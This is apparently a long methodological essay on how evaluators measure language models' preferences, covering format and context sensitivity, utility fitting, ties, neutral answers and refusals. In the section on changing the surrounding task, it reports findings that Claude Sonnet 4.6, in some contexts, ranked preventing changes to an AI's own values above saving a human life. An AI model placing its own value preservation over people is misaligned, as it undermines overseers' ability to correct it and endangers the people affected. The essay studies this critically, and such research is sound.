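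Rewording a prompt is a fair test of a model's consistency only if the meaning stays the same. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave models four options, including a compromise and a reframing of the problem. The original prompt asked the models to consider ethics, feasibility and conflict resolution. With a neutral prompt, all 12 models chose the compromise or the reframing less often. The drop shows that their preference for these options depended partly on the instructions. It is little evidence of erratic answers, because the original prompt named criteria that favour those options.

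### Changing the answer format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) measured how much the format alone can change a model's answers. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Each question had four graded answers, for example from "very important" to "not at all important". The researchers reversed the order of the answers and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text.

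They then rescaled the answers to a 0–1 scale and compared the average shift with how much people's answers differed between 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114. The shift caused by the format was often larger. This is a serious problem for claims that a model's opinions resemble one country's more than another's, because changing the order of the answers can shift the model's responses by more than countries typically differ. The comparison doesn't show that models are more sensitive to format than people are, because national averages differ much less than individuals do. A fair test would have to give both formats to the same people.

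In a second experiment the models judged job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models stated how strongly they favoured one letter over the other. Khan and colleagues changed one feature of the question at a time and placed the results on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Change | Smallest effect among six cultural dimensions | Largest effect |
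|---|---|---|
| Rating letters together or separately | 0.025 | 0.168 |
| Four, five or six points on the scale | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Role of manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 | 0.367 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.015 | 0.770 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the effect sizes for points and roles are spreads among three averages, while the other two compare a pair of averages. Still, the effects within a row vary widely. Asking for reasons had a very large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation and almost none on attitudes to hierarchy, so an evaluator who checked only attitudes to hierarchy would have concluded that the format made little difference.

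Khan and colleagues describe the change of role as trivial. That is debatable, since a career coach and a hiring manager may look for different things in a letter. The number of points on a scale has no such excuse, but it also had the smallest effects. (Whether the scale offers a neutral midpoint can matter much more.)

Letting a model answer in free text avoids fixed options, but a judge, usually another language model, then has to score the text. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 10,000 texts for each value. Several models rated how strongly each text supported or opposed the value, from −10 to 10. The highest and lowest ratings of a text were 7.1 points apart on average, and for 48 percent of texts, the judges disagreed about whether the text supported the value. Rewording the judge's prompt changed a rating by 3.6 points on average.

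The judges agreed more when they ranked texts against each other and a statistical model turned the rankings into scores. The average range fell to 2.8 points, the disagreement about direction to 29 percent of texts and the effect of rewording to 2.3 points. The direction matched human labels in 86.8 percent of cases, up from 82.5. Part of the improvement probably comes from averaging, since each score pools several rankings while a rating is a single judgement. The judges still disagreed about direction often enough that their scores need the same checks as the answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, for example, rewords and repeats its judge's task and compares judges from two model families.

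### Strengthening or weakening one option

The checks so far detect answers that change when they shouldn't. A model that always answers "A" fails the swap, but a model that always picks the longer option would pass both the swap and many rewordings. Ajayi and colleagues therefore test whether the answer changes when it should. If a model prefers a mediocre generator to another good, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that good.

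Their ladders make this idea systematic. The fourth of the seven steps is an outcome from *Utility Engineering*, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of it. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. To stay in, a ladder had to meet three conditions:

- GPT-5.5 preferred the better version in at least 95 percent of direct comparisons.
- There was no strong evidence that the steps changed something other than the intended property.
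- GPT-5.5 could restore the full order from a shuffled list.

One hundred of the 146 ladders met all three conditions. But the second condition was lenient, because only nine ladders clearly passed it and another 115 counted as passing with inconclusive results. Some steps may therefore change more than one thing, which could give a model a reason to like a supposedly better version less.

A ladder's results against one of the 30 comparison statements form a curve of seven win rates, p1 to p7, one per step, and each model has 3,000 such curves. A curve is strictly monotone, in the paper's terms, if it never falls:

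p1 ≤ p2 ≤ … ≤ p7

A curve of 10, 20, 35, 50, 45, 75 and 90 percent fails because of the dip at the fifth step. The paper's main measure is the share of curves that pass. It also reports the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which asks whether choices of the ladder's outcome tend to become more frequent as the steps improve, even if there are dips on the way. The table gives both figures for the three GPT-5.4 models and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched off and on:

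| | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant rise, reasoning off | Significant rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude from the GPT-5.4 models that reasoning helps, because it raised the first measure by 17 to 33 points. They also conclude that size does not reliably help, because the mid-sized Mini did better than the standard model both with and without reasoning. The small Llama-3.1-8B, at 60.0 percent, also slightly exceeded GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These two size comparisons count against the claim in *Utility Engineering* that coherence grows with scale.

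The models could identify the better steps on a ladder. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99.0 percent of the time. Its failures are therefore contradictions among its own choices. For example, it may choose step 5 over step 4 and step 4 over a comparison statement, but choose the comparison statement over step 5. *Utility Engineering* seldom found such circular preferences among outcomes drawn at random.

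### Testing the ladder measure

The share of curves that never fall has two weaknesses. First, it counts a tiny dip as much as a complete reversal. Suppose a model's true win rates are 50 percent at one step and 55 percent at the next. With 20 independent trials at each step, the second step would show fewer wins than the first about 32 percent of the time. Most curves with several such steps would fall at least once by chance alone.

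Chance is a less likely explanation here, since the team set the temperature to zero and the models' win rates were mostly close to 0 or 100 percent. But one stray answer in 20 is enough to make a curve fail. A model's tendency to choose by position can also produce a dip. If the model follows the order of the options at only one step, the win rate at that step will be 50 percent.

The second weakness is that flat curves pass. A model that chooses the comparison statement at all seven steps has a perfectly monotone curve, as does a model that ignores the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves and the highest score of all 16 configurations. With reasoning, 80.1 percent of its curves never fell but only 58.0 percent rose significantly, so at least 22 percent passed without a significant rise. Some of these flat curves are sensible, since no improvement to a generator should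 make it preferable to a cure for a disease, but they provide no evidence of coherence. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning had the opposite pattern, with at least 61 percent of its curves rising significantly but failing because of a dip.

The same problem affects the finding about reasoning. In all three GPT-5.4 models, turning reasoning on made more curves monotone but also made significant rises rarer, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. A fairer comparison would count only the curves where the model's choice changes somewhere along the ladder.

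Ajayi and colleagues include softer measures to address the first weakness. One fits the closest curve that only rises or only falls and calculates how much of the variation that curve explains. The average is 0.932 out of 1, so most dips are small compared with the overall trend. But a model that consistently preferred the worse versions would also score well, because the fitted curve can go in either direction. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks specifically for a rise, and on average 77.2 percent of curves have one. The true number of well-supported rises is probably lower, because the test counts the 20 trials at each step as separate evidence, although repeats in the same order are nearly identical at a temperature of zero.

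The paper's appendix also defines measures that allow for noise. One resamples the trials 2,000 times and counts how often the curve is monotone, and another counts only dips between steps whose error bars don't overlap. These measures would address the objection about small dips most directly, but the result tables don't include them.

The results by topic need similar care. When models answered without reasoning, 68 percent of curves about life and species were monotone, compared with 40 percent for religion and 38 percent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, and argue that noise alone would affect all topics equally. But noise has more effect when options are close in worth, and how close they are may differ by topic. The figures are also based on only four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom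 and one for religion.

### How a fitted utility can still predict well

Utility models can predict unseen choices accurately even when the choices contradict each other this often. Ajayi and colleagues found both in the same data. They fitted a utility model to 80 percent of the pairs, with one slope for the step of the ladder and one constant for each comparison statement, then used it to predict the rest. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher probability to a trial where the AI model chose the ladder's outcome than to one where it didn't. The AUC averaged 91.8 percent. It fell to 66.4 percent when they shuffled the step labels, so the steps helped with the prediction. Yet about 40 percent of the curves contained a dip.

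A threshold rule can predict most results even when no curve is monotone. Suppose a ladder's outcome loses at steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 and wins at steps 4, 6 and 7. The rule "it wins from step 4 upwards" predicts six of the seven results. If every curve looked like this, the rule would be right 86 percent of the time, yet every curve would fail the monotonicity test. Accuracy averages over all comparisons, most of which are easy, while the monotonicity test fails a whole curve for a single result out of order.

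Held-out choices also come from the same experiment as the choices used for the fit, with the same wording, answer format and surrounding task. High accuracy on them shows that the fit extends to new pairs under those conditions, but not whether it holds when the conditions change.

### Changing the surrounding task

People rarely ask a chatbot which of two outcomes it prefers; the choice comes up when they ask it to write something. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) examined whether the writing task affects the choice. They told each of five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A fifth, neutral condition contained only the question. The models could reason briefly before choosing between two options, and the main patterns also held when they had to answer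 immediately. The team collected over 1.2 million choices.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "better vibes" and higher life expectancy. The team left out choices that changed when the options were swapped, about a fifth of the total. They then tested every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a significant difference in 37 percent of the tests. For Llama-3.3-70B, on which the team also ran controls, the share of significant tests was 37 percent for changes of context, 10 percent for paraphrases, and 5 percent for changes of temperature, which is the rate expected by chance.

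The second experiment repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes and a separate fit for each context. The broad order changed little between contexts. The average Spearman correlation between two contexts was 0.96, largely because outcomes such as nuclear war stay near the bottom in any context. But 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. These changes were small, averaging 2.5 places out of 50. They were largest for outcomes about animals, human lives and the model's own future, and the most alarming claims in *Utility Engineering* are about the last two.

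One of these changes would matter a great deal in a safety assessment. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing changes to an AI's own values ranked above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video blog script, and for none in the other three contexts. Someone who tested only the neutral question would have reported that preventing a death ranked higher in every region.

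Exchange rates between outcomes changed more across contexts than ranks did. Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. They did this in five contexts and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure compares the two most extreme contexts, and the average difference between any two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Random error alone would also push both figures above 1. Ratios that changed by a factor of 38 or more deserve little weight, because a ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. With a large sum of money as the denominator, the value of a human life still varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median.

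The neutral question produced the second most unusual rankings, after the Reddit post, and moved all five models towards favouring countries of the Global North. Evaluators who use a bare question are therefore measuring preferences in another, atypical context rather than a neutral baseline.

### Telling noise from sensitivity to context

None of these failures proves that a model lacks preferences. The variation may be noise around a real preference, or a reasonable response to a different situation. People are inconsistent too, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* notes that nobody has settled whether order and wording affect models more than they affect people.

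Noise shrinks when an evaluator averages over repeats. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, use this fact to separate it from lasting contradictions. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's wishes and asked for prices in two ways: the most that the person would pay for one item, and the change in price that would make two offers equally attractive. They write each response as

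response = value implied by the best-fitting utility + persistent discrepancy + noise

If the answers reflected a single utility, the middle term would be zero. The team asked every question 15 times and rejected that hypothesis for all six models. The discrepancies were modest for flights and apartments, at 2 to 6 percent of the price, but were 19 to 45 percent for hotels. In 2 to 12 percent of comparisons, the two ways of asking clearly favoured different offers. These answers concern a described person's preferences, not the model's own, but the method works for either. The method also requires dollar answers to agree exactly, which is much stricter than requiring a consistent ranking.

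A lapse rate deals with another kind of noise. The ranking models described earlier expect errors mainly when two options are close in worth. A lapse is a choice that ignores their worth altogether and can happen anywhere. If lapses occur with probability ε, then

P(a over b) = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^−(u_a − u_b)) + ε / 2

With utilities 5 units apart and no lapses, the model picks the better option 99 percent of the time. With a lapse rate of 10 percent, it does so 94 percent of the time. A fit without a lapse rate can match that figure only by shrinking the gap from 5 units to 2.8, which understates a strong preference. When the utilities are 0.2 units apart, the lapse rate makes little difference (54 percent instead of 55). Evaluators can therefore recognise lapses by looking for errors on easy comparisons. Lapses should also occur in different places from run to run, so a dip that returns at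 the same step of the same ladder needs another explanation.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits a model of this kind to choices in three economic games. The model estimates preferences together with a lapse rate, the precision of the choices, a tendency to repeat the last action and limits on planning ahead. The researchers ran 100 scenarios ten times each to measure variability, and another 400 once each to cover more situations. The full model predicted unseen choices better than a version that fitted only preferences and assumed nearly perfect decisions. The paper acknowledges that different combinations of preferences and decision-making limits can fit the same data. For example, a small contribution to a shared fund may come from little concern for others or from a failure to think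 ahead.

A context term tests the other explanation. The evaluator lets the utility of an outcome differ by context:

u_a in context c = u_a + d_a,c

The adjustment d is worth keeping if it improves predictions of new choices in the same context. An adjustment fitted to random lapses would not do so, because lapses don't favour any particular outcome. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that the adjustment would often help, since all five models moved in the same direction under the neutral question and under the video blog script. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the most sensitive of the five and Llama-3.1-8B the least, which we would not expect if the shifts came from weak models' mistakes.

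Even a systematic shift could mean either that the model weighs the outcomes differently when it writes for Reddit or that it is predicting what a Reddit user would want to say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

Whether the shift is reasonable depends on what changed in the question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also tested its dilemmas on people and found that changes to the circumstances made them more willing to break a rule. Details about relationships had the largest effect. The analysis accounted for differences between participants and between scenarios, so a few unusual people or stories cannot explain the result. A model that responds to such details may be showing good judgement, but there is no similar justification for changing its opinion because "very important" has moved from the top of a list to the bottom.

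The claim an evaluator can make about a single item depends on which changes alter the model's answer. If the answer changes when the options are reordered, the evaluator cannot say which option the model favours. If reordering and rewording don't change the answer but a different task does, the evaluator has to name the task, as in "when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked this outcome above that one". In that case, a hospital should test the model inside the software its staff will use, with the same instructions and kind of records.

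## Counting ties, "it depends" and refusals

For most of the choices in the rankings above, models had to pick one of two options. When a prompt also allows "equal" or "it depends", some models give one of these answers almost every time. The same set of responses can show a strong preference or almost none, depending on how the evaluator counts answers that favour neither side.

### Five reasons for not choosing

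Suppose a relative who looks after a patient asks to see the patient's record, and a hospital asks a model whether to share it. The model may fail to choose for at least five reasons, which a follow-up can usually tell apart:

| Reason | Typical reply | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | "Both options are equally good." | Improve one option slightly. The model should now choose it. |
| Incomparability | "Nobody can weigh these against each other." | Improve one option slightly. The model should still not choose. |
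| Missing facts | "It depends on whether the patient agreed." | Supply the fact. The model should now choose. |
| Refusal by policy | "I can't make decisions about medical records." | Make one option far better. The model should still decline. |
| Unreadable output | A reply that breaks off before the answer | Read the reply, or ask again and allow more room. |

Mazeika and colleagues changed the sum by thousands of dollars to show that GPT-4o's repeated "A" expressed indifference between $3,000 and a car. But a large enough improvement can also settle a choice between incomparable options. An indifferent model should take even $3,100 over the car. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" at $2,900 and at $3,100, incomparability would explain its answers just as well as indifference.

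A forced-choice prompt turns all five cases into preferences, since it accepts nothing else. The prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) limits the model's vocabulary to "A" or "B" and forbids answers that start with "I cannot". Wording can also turn refusals into preferences. *Utility Engineering*'s first author, Mazeika, explained in a forum comment that, to avoid refusals, the team asked about saving people from a terminal illness rather than simply about preferring people of one nationality. A model that misunderstood the question still gives a readable letter, which is counted as a preference.

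Some of these manufactured preferences look firm because the model makes the same choice when the order of the options is reversed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports how often a model instead picked the same position in both orders, so that position alone settled the choice. For Qwen 3 14B, this never happened when one option was plainly better. It happened in 16 percent of choices that traded a higher return against more risk, and in 39 percent of choices between options that a fitted utility rated equal. In the other 61 percent of those equal-rated choices, the model chose the same option in both orders. The fitted utility may be slightly off, but an evaluator who saw only the choices would record a clear preference each time.

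### How often models decline to choose

Mahajan and colleagues measured how often 24 models choose a neutral option when offered one. They used the 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas from LitmusValues and added two answers, "equal" and "it depends / cannot decide". To measure stated preferences, they used five question templates to ask which of two values should generally take priority. To measure revealed preferences, they listed the four possible answers in an instruction before each dilemma. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies into the same four categories, so refusals had no category of their own.

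The neutrality rate, the share of answers that pick neither side, ranged from 48.2 to 100 percent across models for stated preferences. When faced with concrete dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still usually chose an action, while versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly all of them.

A high neutrality rate is reasonable for stated preferences. Whether privacy should come before care depends on the case, so "it depends" is a sensible answer to the general question. The same answer is harder to interpret when a dilemma describes the situation in detail, because the model may lack a fact or may be avoiding the decision.

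Mahajan and colleagues then correlated each model's stated and revealed rankings under three protocols:

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Spearman's ρ between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded choice | Forced choice | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded choice | Expanded choice | Near zero or negative for many models |

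They attribute the rise to the neutral option removing weak comparisons from the stated ranking and leaving the firm ones, which match the model's choices better. This is plausible, but the extra options may also have changed how models chose between the two values. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) warns that a third alternative can fundamentally alter preferences. To separate the explanations, one could keep the forced-choice answers and remove only the pairs on which the same model was neutral in the expanded format. If ρ rose just as much, removing weak comparisons would account for the gain.

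The apparent effect of capability also depended on the protocol. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, more capable models tended to have a higher ρ when only the stated preferences allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58, p = 0.02). The Pearson correlation for the same data was weaker, at 0.42 (p = 0.11), and the other two protocols showed no clear relationship. An evaluator who ran only one protocol could therefore have reported a relationship or none, depending on which protocol they chose.

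### What happens when neutral answers disappear

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of all their rankings. They accept that "it depends" can be a valid position, but point out that it gives no direction and that keeping such answers would fill the rankings with ties. They recommend that future work model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

That recommendation is right, because dropping the answers causes several problems. The most basic is a shortage of data. The stated preferences rest on 1,200 questions per model. If a model is neutral on 95 percent of them, 60 answers remain, or seven or eight per value. A model that is neutral on 98 percent of the 3,000 dilemmas also leaves 60 decisions for ranking 16 values, and the team excluded only models that were neutral on more than 99 percent. Random error in rankings based on so few answers pulls the correlation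 between them towards zero, so a ρ near zero is little evidence that a model's choices conflict with its statements.

Dropping answers also unbalances the comparisons. Before any are dropped, every value is paired with every other value equally often. Suppose a model takes a side on creativity only when the alternative is adaptability, and then always picks creativity. Creativity's win rate is 100 percent, which ranks it above privacy even if the model picked privacy in 90 percent of its comparisons with all 15 other values.

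The resulting ranking can also be much stricter than the model's answers. In a further experiment, Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and told the model always to follow the higher-ranked value. Only a few models' choices moved closer to their rankings, and those of Claude models consistently moved further away. Mahajan and colleagues see this as a weakness of steering by prompt. Another possible reason is that the rankings came only from the decided answers, so a model that had answered "it depends" to most pairs was told to follow a strict order it had never endorsed.

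### One set of answers, several scores

In a constructed example, a model faces 100 dilemmas between privacy and care. It chooses privacy in 12 and care in 3, and answers "it depends" in the other 85. How strongly the model appears to favor privacy depends heavily on how those 85 answers are counted.

| Treatment of the 85 neutral answers | Privacy's win rate | Privacy's Elo lead over care |
|---|---|---|
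| Leave them out | 80% | 241 |
| Half a win for each side | 54.5% | 31 |
| A full win for each side | 52.4% | 17 |
| All count as choices for care | 12% | −346 |
| All count as choices for privacy | 97% | 604 |

Using the formula in the section on ranking, the Elo lead is 400 × log10(12/3), or about 241 points, if the neutral answers are left out, and 400 × log10(54.5/45.5), or about 31, if each counts as half a win. A reader who sees only the Elo lead would think the model strongly favours privacy in the first case and barely favours it in the second. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) describes the first three treatments as the usual ones, and Chatbot Arena has used half wins.

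The last two rows give the lower and upper bounds on the model's forced-choice win rate for privacy. Both treat each neutral answer as a choice that the evaluator failed to observe. The first row counts all of these choices for care, and the second counts them all for privacy. If the 15 decided answers stayed the same, the win rate must lie between 12 and 97 percent. The range is so wide because we can infer very little about the other 85 answers from those 15.

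How to count a response that doesn't choose an option depends on why the model didn't choose. If the model is indifferent, each option should get half a win. If the question lacks a fact the model needs, the evaluator should add it and ask again. If a reply is unreadable, or a refusal may conceal a preference, the evaluator should report the lowest and highest scores possible given the missing answer. Incomparable options can't be placed on a single scale, so the evaluator has to report the number of such cases alongside the score.

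Leaving out neutral answers is correct if the question is only which side the model takes when it takes one. Even then, 15 decisions give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 93 percent. The 80 percent figure also makes the model look identical to one that chose privacy in 80 of the 100 dilemmas and care in 20. A hospital would notice the difference, because the model with 15 decisions leaves the other 85 cases undecided.

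### Models that allow for ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties. Roger Davidson added one in 1970. With π_i = e^β_i for the strength of value i,

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

P(tie) = ν√(π_i π_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_i π_j))

The parameter ν (nu) sets how common ties are. At ν = 0 there are no ties, and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. At ν = 1, two equally strong values tie a third of the time. In the example, a strength ratio of 4 and a ν of 85/√(12 × 3), about 14.2, reproduce the 12, 3 and 85 exactly.

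A ratio of 4 is again a lead of 241 points, as if there were no ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains why. Davidson's model is equivalent to first deciding whether there is a tie and, if not, picking a winner by Bradley-Terry. With only one pair of values, ν accounts for all the ties. When many pairs share the same ν, ties do affect the strengths, because a pair that ties unusually often must be close in strength. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when every pair is compared equally often, the model gives the same ranking as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie, which is equivalent to counting each tie as half a win.

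An older model by Rao and Kupper assumes that a tie occurs whenever the difference between two options falls below a threshold:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + νπ_j)

Here ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. This model also fits the 12, 3 and 85 exactly, but it puts privacy only 129 points ahead. Without the neutral option, Davidson's formula predicts 80 choices in 100 for privacy, because it keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same however common ties are. The Rao-Kupper model predicts about 68. An evaluator can test these predictions by giving the AI model the same dilemmas with and without the neutral option.

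Neither model is certain to do better than simple counting. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* found that, with a single ν, these models' predictions of ties on Chatbot Arena data had errors of more than 10 percent. Letting ν vary between pairs of chatbots reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. In *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, Davidson's model fitted the data worse than the simple rules for counting ties. This may be partly because it has the harder task of predicting which comparisons end in a tie.

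### Ties that come from the question

Both tie models assume that ties become more likely as two options get closer in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, where 30 to 40 percent of votes are draws. Rating systems usually move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a draw. When the team left out these adjustments, accuracy in predicting the next vote, including draws, rose by an average of 0.5 to 3 percent of its previous level, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no improvement, so having fewer votes cannot explain the gain.

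Draws depended more on the kind of question than on the chatbots' ratings. GPT-4.1 scored 3,000 of the users' questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 percent more likely on the easiest questions and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones. They were almost equally common whether or not the two chatbots had similar ratings. Even among the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps, draws were only 4 to 11 percent less likely.

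These effects are modest, and the draws came from people judging the quality of answers. But dilemmas about values can produce ties in a similar way. If a dilemma about a medical record doesn't say whether the patient consented, "it depends" is a good answer whatever a model's priorities are. Evaluators can look for this by calculating a neutrality rate for each dilemma across all models. Where most models decline, the dilemma probably lacks something. If one model declines dilemmas that the others decide, the cause more likely lies in that model. (An item response model with a separate stage for refusals can estimate both influences together.)

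### When a neutral option removes a bias

Khan and colleagues used the neutral option to retest the best-known result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. They asked GPT-4o how strongly it preferred saving a person from one of the same 11 countries to saving a person from another. GPT-4o answered on two scales, a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle and a four-point scale without that option. The team asked about every pair in both directions, three times each, at a temperature of 1. They then rescaled the ratings to a 0-to-1 range and averaged them for each country.

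On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time (330 answers, judging from the design), so every country scored exactly 0.50. On the four-point scale, the scores differed and formed a hierarchy of countries broadly like the one *Utility Engineering* had reported. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences largely result from how the evaluator asks.

The experiment is not an exact replication. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged ratings, whereas *Utility Engineering* derived exchange rates from fitted utility curves. They also always compared one life with one life, so "no preference" could mean either that a model values the lives equally or that it refuses to compare them. Repeating the five-point question with unequal numbers would distinguish the two. A model that values all lives equally should prefer saving ten Americans to saving one Japanese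 person, while a model that has learned not to compare nationalities might still answer "no preference".

Mazeika defended forced choice in replies to other critics of *Utility Engineering*, arguing that indifferent people also have to pick something in such experiments, and that random utility models, which include Thurstone's, correctly record the result as indifference. In the same discussion, Mazeika reported that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering, and compared models' values without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people.

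The defence holds if an indifferent model picks at random or always picks the same letter, because averaging over both orders then gives 50 percent. But Khan and colleagues also averaged over both orders, and the countries still received different scores on the four-point scale. Unless those differences are due to chance, something other than position determined the answers.

### What replaces a neutral answer

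When models can't give a neutral answer, the answers they give instead are partly informative. *MuSeToM* (2026) asks models whether an event in a story changed a character's belief, with and without an option for insufficient information. When the right answer was no, models answered "yes" 35.0 percent of the time with the option and 41.7 percent without it. When the right answer was yes, they answered "yes" 59.2 percent of the time with the option and 76.7 percent without it. Removing the option increased wrong "yes" answers, but it increased right ones by more. The test covered only four models, with one answer per condition.

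Models may also apply a rule of their own when the information they have doesn't settle a question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of people's preferences and asked questions that the lists did not settle. One type of question asked which of two bundles a person would prefer when neither bundle was better item by item. The prompt didn't mention that the answer might be unknown. All four models nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained one item and the other contained 20. Choices that follow such a rule are consistent, so a utility model would fit them well even though the lists imply no preference.

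Irrelevant associations can decide the answer too. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models choose on behalf of imaginary users. In one test, the prompt described a user's attitude to risk, said that the user had no preference about colours, and asked which of two phone cases the user would take. Changing only the unrelated trait noticeably shifted the choice in 38 to 76 percent of 477 such test cases, depending on the model, even though the models correctly reported the lack of a preference when asked. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, the figure was at most 3.6 percent.

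These were imaginary users' preferences, but a similar mechanism could explain the results for GPT-4o. The model may give every country the same value when ties are allowed, while associations with a country's name push its answers in a consistent direction when it has to choose. This would still matter if a hospital's software made the model rank two patients without allowing ties, because the ranking could depend on nationality.

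### Reporting neutral answers

The neutrality rate also depends on how the evaluator asks. When *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of choices between transplant patients, offered an explicit coin toss, models took it in very few cases and much less often than people did. This may be partly because a coin toss still decides who gets the organ, unlike an answer of "it depends". Hosseini and colleagues found that an option for insufficient information helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions, but led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose it even when the question had an answer. In the templates that Mahajan and colleagues published, "equal" is always C and "it depends" is always D, so a model's bias towards a letter could also raise or lower its neutrality rate.

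An evaluator should therefore publish the exact wording and order of the options. For each model and pair of values, the report should give how often the model chose each value, with separate counts of "equal", "it depends", refusals and unreadable replies. It should also show the win rate among decided answers and the two bounds beside these counts.

The bounds determine how much the evaluator can claim. To say "This model favours privacy over care in these dilemmas", the evaluator needs a lower bound above 50 percent, which means the model chose privacy in more than half of all the dilemmas, including those it left undecided. The lower bound in the example is 12 percent, so the evaluator can say only that the model gave a neutral answer in 85 of 100 dilemmas and chose privacy in 12 of the other 15.

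Neutrality rates are comparable between models that saw the same options in the same wording. An evaluator can claim that one model favours privacy more than another across all the dilemmas only if their bounds do not overlap. The model that chose privacy in 80 dilemmas and care in 20 has a win rate of exactly 80 percent, which lies inside the other model's range of 12 to 97 percent. The counts show that the other model declines to choose far more often, but the evaluator can compare the two models' leanings only on the 15 dilemmas that both decided.

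## Comparing two value profiles with a correlation

Twenty models with scores on 16 values form 190 pairs, and comparing every pair value by value would take 3,040 comparisons. Evaluators therefore usually reduce each pair to one correlation, and often compare models with human populations in the same way. A correlation near 1 means that values with higher scores in one profile also tend to have higher scores in the other. It does not show that the two models share the same values.

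### Correlation without agreement

Suppose two models rate the importance of five values on a scale from 1 to 10. One model gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other gives 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Pearson's r is 1.0, even though the second model rates every value 5 points higher than the first.

Lecture notes from the Personality Project split the distance between two profiles into level, scatter and pattern. Slightly rearranged and averaged over the values, the formula is

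mean squared difference = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (s_x − s_y)² + 2 s_x s_y (1 − r)

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the two profiles and s_x and s_y are their standard deviations. Only the last term contains r. In the example the mean squared difference is 25, and all of it comes from the first term. For the win rates in the opening section (90 to 10 percent in one model, 54 to 46 percent in the other) it is 648, and all of it comes from the second term.

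Lawrence Lin proposed a coefficient that is sensitive to all three terms in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). It measures how closely pairs of readings follow the 45-degree line on which they would be equal:

r_c = 2 s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here s_xy is the covariance. The ratings of 1 to 5 and 6 to 10 give 2 × 2 / (2 + 2 + 25), or about 0.14. (The program in Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* divides by n − 1 to calculate the variances, which gives 0.17.) The two sets of win rates score 0.20. The ratings score low because they differ in level, and the win rates because they differ in spread, so the coefficient should be reported with the means and standard deviations.

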